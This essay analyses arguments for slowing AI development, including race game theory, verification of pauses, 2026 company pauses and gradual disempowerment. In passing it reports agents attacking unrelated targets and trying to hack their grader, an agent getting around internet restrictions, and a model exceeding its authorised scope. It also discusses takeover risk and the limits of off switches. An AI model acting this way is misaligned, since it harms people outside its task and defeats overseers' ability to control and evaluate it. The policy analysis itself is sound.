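Health gains could be the most valuable benefit of AI. The Korea Times column predicts early benefits from better management of chronic illness and faster drug discovery, and argues that AI's harms are no reason to abandon it. But the benefits can vary between doctors performing the same procedure. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but experienced doctors did not. This suggests that a hospital could keep AI for inexperienced doctors and withdraw it from experienced ones without detecting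 fewer polyps.

Reversal would also hurt people who have invested money or years of training in AI. They can't recover that money or time whatever society decides, so having spent it is no reason to continue. The harm from reversal is the future income they would lose, and a government could compensate them for some of it.

People also invest less in a technology that they expect a government to restrict. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended. Rules announced in advance, with clear conditions for reversal, should deter investors less than a sudden ban.

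### The recession argument

Some people argue against slowing down because a sudden halt to AI investment could cause a recession, although Furman doubts that it would. At 2026 spending levels, a halt would directly remove at most about 0.6% of US GDP, not counting imported equipment. Falling share prices and bad debts would add to the loss.

A slump of this kind would be temporary, because builders, lenders and workers would eventually find other things to do, and lower interest rates would help. The harm that a halt prevents could go on for decades. If a halt cost 2% of one year's GDP and prevented harm worth 0.2% of GDP every year, it would pay for itself in ten years.

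The cost of a halt also grows if companies keep increasing their investment. If spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, as some forecasters expect, a halt would directly remove about 0.8% of GDP, and lenders would have more outstanding loans to lose. If society will have to stop eventually, the risk of recession is a reason to stop sooner, or at least to stop increasing spending.

In the worked example, this transition cost is part of k. Suppose harm from AI would cost society 60, while reversal would cost 40 now but 70 after several more years of investment. If AI proved harmful now, society would reverse and lose 40. If it proved harmful later, society would lose less by putting up with the harm, so even a perfectly rational government would keep a technology it wished it had never adopted.

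This argument has two limits. If AI turns out to be worth having, there will be no halt to pay for, and stopping early would lose its benefits. The cost of a halt can also fall without a ban, because the direct loss depends on how much companies are spending when they stop. A gradual slowdown would therefore do less damage than an abrupt one.

Continued adoption could cause a slump too. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, point out that automation reduces the share of income going to workers, who spend a large part of what they earn, so demand may fall even as firms can produce more. They find that a central bank can turn such a slump into a boom by loosening policy, though AI makes the bank's choice between inflation and unemployment harder in the short run.

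### Limits chosen in advance

The economist Dani Rodrik argues for deliberate limits for a different reason. In an essay for Social Europe, he compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, which increase people's abilities for a while and harm them later. People who hand their thinking to AI may lose the understanding that comes from doing the work. Because the benefits come first, he expects the temptation to be very strong. As an example of setting limits in advance, he cites Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens. Companies, employers, professions and governments could all set such limits.

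This explains why people might fail to stop even when stopping would benefit them, as in Lambiotte's model. But Odysseus knew what the Sirens did to sailors, while Rodrik offers little evidence on how large the loss of understanding will be. The experiments so far don't show a lasting loss of established skills. The argument is strongest for people still learning, since employers and schools can require some unaided practice at a modest cost and loosen the rule if it proves unnecessary.

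One reply is that most of the economy is changing slowly enough to adjust without special limits. The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) notes that electricity took a long time to raise productivity, and cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 3.3% of the world's jobs are in the group most exposed to generative AI. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay Jones wrote before joining Anthropic, where he has been a paid employee since 30 June 2026, gives a reason for the delay. Computers have 100 million times more transistors than those available in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because slower human tasks still hold up the work.

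These "weak links" don't make adjustment safe. Jones thinks growth could accelerate sharply once AI has automated nearly all of them, so rapid growth might follow a long period of slow growth.

Slow adoption also reduces the economic losses from a pause, since few businesses would have made much use of the delayed models. In his Mint column, Rajan accepts that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly but concludes that society isn't ready for a large-scale rollout. He supports slowing data-centre construction to gain time. He would also tax companies' use of AI and give them credits for training employees, to encourage them to redesign jobs around AI rather than replace workers.

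## Strategic arguments and the 2026 attempts to slow frontier development

The economic arguments are mostly about what would be best for society as a whole, but nobody makes decisions about AI for the whole world. A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. Whether rivals could slow down together depends largely on how dangerous they think the race is and how much they think the winner would gain.

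### The race as a game

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so wins and losses average out to 0, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by D. If only one races, it wins, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% because it has time to be a little more careful. The racer's expected payoff is then 10 − 0.15D, and the other country's is −10 − 0.15D.

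| What a country does | Payoff if catastrophe costs 40 | Payoff if catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 0 | 0 |
| Races while its rival holds back | 4 | −5 |
| Holds back while its rival races | −16 | −25 |
| Races, and so does its rival | −8 | −20 |

When the loss from catastrophe is 40, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get −8, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. An agreement to hold back needs enforcement because either country would gain 4 by breaking it.

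When the loss from catastrophe is 100, each country prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each country will hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will too, so the two need only convince each other that they will. If the loss is 70, the required confidence rises to 93%. Below about 67 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and above 200 holding back is best even if the rival races.

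*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, builds a fuller model. It finds the same three situations and a fourth, in which the leader prefers to pause but the country behind keeps racing to close the gap.

### Beliefs about the danger and the prize

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country cares about its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone falls behind on that measure. The measure omits the shared risk from AI, on the grounds that defeat by a rival seems immediate while that risk lies in the future. The result therefore applies to leaders who ignore the risk or heavily discount it.

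*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the case for an assurance game. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, and that is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who expects the advantage but not a very large risk. It doesn't prove that the risk is large enough to create an assurance game, though, since a government could expect rapid growth and still trust its own engineers to control the result.

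The payoff from winning matters as much as the danger. If winning is worth 20 instead of 10 and losing is worth −20, a lone racer gets 5 even when catastrophe is worth −100, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Officials who think this way have little reason to agree to limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that such officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

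There are good reasons to think the prize is smaller than this. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that rivals may copy, steal or independently rediscover what the winner built. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that, to keep its advantage, the winner would also have to stop everyone else from catching up. If the prize is worth 5 and a catastrophe −40, a lone racer's payoff is −1, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

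### Checking that a rival has stopped

Verification helps in both versions of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose inspectors sometimes catch a secret project before it succeeds, and the other country then starts racing too. The cheating country gets 4 if the inspectors miss the project and −8 if they catch it, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once they catch more than one project in three. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that a verified agreement is more stable because a country that breaks it would find it harder to build a large lead.

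The main difficulty is knowing what to inspect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. The New Indian Express argues that AI research is like an underground test, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

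The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would have the US and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities. Another draft plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also makes assurance against secret projects a central aim. It acknowledges that serious political obstacles remain and that some future advances in AI could make reliable monitoring impossible.

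Even a well-monitored pause may become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that if countries keep adding computing power during a pause, a cheat needs less and less time to get ahead. Suppose a secret project would take 12 months with the chips available when the pause begins. If those chips double every year, then after five years the same computation takes

12 months / 2⁵ ≈ 11 days.

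Real projects would not speed up this much, because researchers also need time to think and a secret project could use only some of the chips. But inspections twice a year could be frequent enough at the start of a pause and far too infrequent by the end, unless the agreement also limits new chips.

### How much time a lead can buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make AI safer. He thinks slowing development made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

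The leaders aren't that far ahead. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's later estimate that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months, but only on cybersecurity tasks.

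If American companies stopped completely and a Chinese company six months behind carried on as before, the Chinese company would catch up in six months. If the American companies worked at half speed instead, catching up would take longer. But if both sides were heading for the same dangerous capability, the American companies still couldn't delay reaching it by more than six months without arriving second.

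But followers would probably slow down, because they depend partly on the leaders. They can copy methods that others have shown to work, train on a stronger model's output (distillation) or steal a model. Amodei accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a follower with nobody to copy moved at half its usual speed, it would need a year to close a six-month gap. At a quarter of its usual speed, it would need two years.

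A six-month lead could provide the time Amodei wants only if between half and three-quarters of the followers' pace came from the leaders' work. With a 12-month lead, the share is between zero and half. Nobody has measured the actual share. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports, distillation and theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and all of these would lengthen the lead. But the country behind may see these measures as an attempt to win the race, and would then be harder to persuade that both sides should slow down.

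In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks no plausible lead over China is that long, so the slowdown would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that the US was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would restart research as slowly as possible without losing.

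### The first pauses

Companies began to slow parts of their work in the summer of 2026. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about "pacing the frontier", a phrase Amodei later adopted. The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

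In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI stopped more training in September after another agent got around its internet restrictions. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. GPT-6.2 Astra came out that autumn.

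*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. As Siegler acknowledged, the AI companies had no agreement to slow down together. Each paused alone, briefly and mostly in response to its own failures. The pauses show that a company will accept a delay of a few weeks to fix a problem it can see, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a year's delay to reduce a risk it shares with its rivals.

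In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that stops alone falls behind and may do little to reduce the danger. But if every company adopts the same rule, only the leader can ever pause, and Amodei estimates that the leader is usually only a few months ahead.

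### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack made him worry that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
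2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The New Indian Express reports that the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, but Amodei did not ask for training to stop.

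The other companies responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). However, an endorsement commits a company to very little. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a company that intends to keep racing has reason to praise restraint, because it gains if its rivals believe it and slow down.

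Evaluators inside the companies could make such promises easier to check. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff have "employee-like" access at Anthropic, but only as long as company policy allows it. One person who co-wrote METR's report on Anthropic declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR would now require anyone in that position to withdraw. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, who are more independent.

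### What governments agreed to

Trump rejected a slowdown. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. If the risk were zero, both countries in the game would get 0 whether they raced or held back, so they would gain nothing from an agreement.

The Trump administration agreed to two more limited measures. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue about the technology. Then, on 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but is voluntary and has no legal force.

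Neither measure limits the pace of development, although both could help with assurance. A government that hears about an accident in its rival's laboratories may decide the shared risk is larger than it thought. The New Indian Express notes that in the KU Leuven model, a country that is behind stops racing when it sees catastrophe as more damaging, but not when it has fewer chips. It criticises Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

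### November and December 2026

Eight weeks after Amodei's essay, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express reports that some critics called Anthropic's position contradictory. Amodei had given the acceleration as a reason to slow down, so the doubling does not prove that he was insincere, but it does show that the calls for restraint had not yet achieved much. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would hold progress back over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that assessment.

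The most prominent call for a pause came from Paul Christiano, a former head of the US government's AI Safety Institute. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, Christiano (2026) wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, published on 16 November, he put the chance of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence in that time at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

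Christiano argues for pausing immediately mostly because of the risk of theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If a rival can steal the latest methods, a company that later needs to slow down for safety won't have a lead that lets it do so. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months.

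A pause of that length could use up the whole US lead over China. But followers would also have fewer new methods to steal, and a lead that anyone can steal is worth very little. Better security is justified even if Christiano's probabilities are much too high. Stopping research in the meantime is harder to justify if they are, because a company with several years could improve its security and its algorithms at the same time.

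Christiano admits that his view is not widely held. According to Mother Jones, even most people who worry about an AI takeover expect it to take years, not months. OpenAI's research found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one METR used for Anthropic. On the other side, Mowshowitz quotes the AI Futures Project's call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

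On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 staff to safety-related work, though smaller-scale research continued.

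Amodei also asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland has estimated how much time these measures would gain:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
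| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the model that starts training in January can use better methods. These estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, which failed to predict the acceleration in 2026, and he calls them very uncertain. Even if the true delays are twice as long, each of these measures would provide less than the year or two that Amodei asked for in September.

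Outsiders also cannot confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic released new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November, so its customers noticed no slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

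Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Amodei within hours. A longer Chinese version of the same report, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes their proposal for an adjustable limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its safeguards work at one level before moving to the next. They suggest measuring a model's level by how well it predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies calculate this differently. Unlike Amodei, they don't say what part the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

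Companies that agree among themselves to slow down could be breaking competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, arguing that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate about AI is public and voters are wary of the industry.

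Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also opposes a slowdown. He has a financial interest because his company sells the chips developers use to train new models, but the AI companies have financial interests too. Each new model costs more than the last, and Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues that a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how the companies will turn a profit. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though some funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining a major index.

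### How dependence changes the politics

Most opposition to slowing frontier development comes from people who expect better models to bring them money or national power. The general public has less reason to resist, since nobody depends on a model that does not exist yet. Restricting AI that people already use would be harder, and even more so if the public loses influence over the decision.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI rebellion. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to heed people. For example, an insurer's claims assessors could stop all payments by striking over a faulty model, but once the insurer has replaced them with AI, they can only complain.

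Some political scientists make a similar argument about oil states, whose governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. The comparison suggests that the institutions a country has before AI becomes economically dominant may matter a great deal.

Democracies also look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do very little paid work and rarely serve as soldiers, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. In the November midterms, candidates who had promised to slow data-centre construction did well, so voters could still put pressure on the industry. But this reply holds only if elections stay fair and governments can carry out what voters want, so it doesn't apply to countries without free elections.

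Sienicki and Sienicki describe a stage between delegating decisions to AI and permanent disempowerment. At this stage, people have lost real influence over the results but could still win it back. Companies have clearly begun to delegate decisions, but most could still stop using AI without much trouble. The argument is therefore a warning about where heavy dependence could lead, with little indication of how soon.

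A society could also lose the practical ability to stop an AI system while keeping the legal authority to do so. The Pentagon had clear authority to remove Claude but needed about seven months to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki list several reasons an off switch might not be enough, including copies running in many places, people's dependence on the system and the difficulty of noticing a problem in time. If many institutions share one model, they will tend to fail together.

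Suppose a regulator finds that a model is unfairly rejecting insurance claims. If one small insurer uses the model, the regulator can order it to stop, and customers can move elsewhere. If every insurer uses it and none has kept trained assessors, the same order would stop payments across the country. The regulator would probably ask for a gradual fix instead. The model's developer would know this and could use it in negotiations.

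A pause in frontier development would do little to reduce society's dependence on AI. A rule that essential services must be able to run without AI for a few weeks would address it more directly. A country could adopt such a rule without waiting for its rivals, because keeping some trained staff does not mean giving up a lead in AI.
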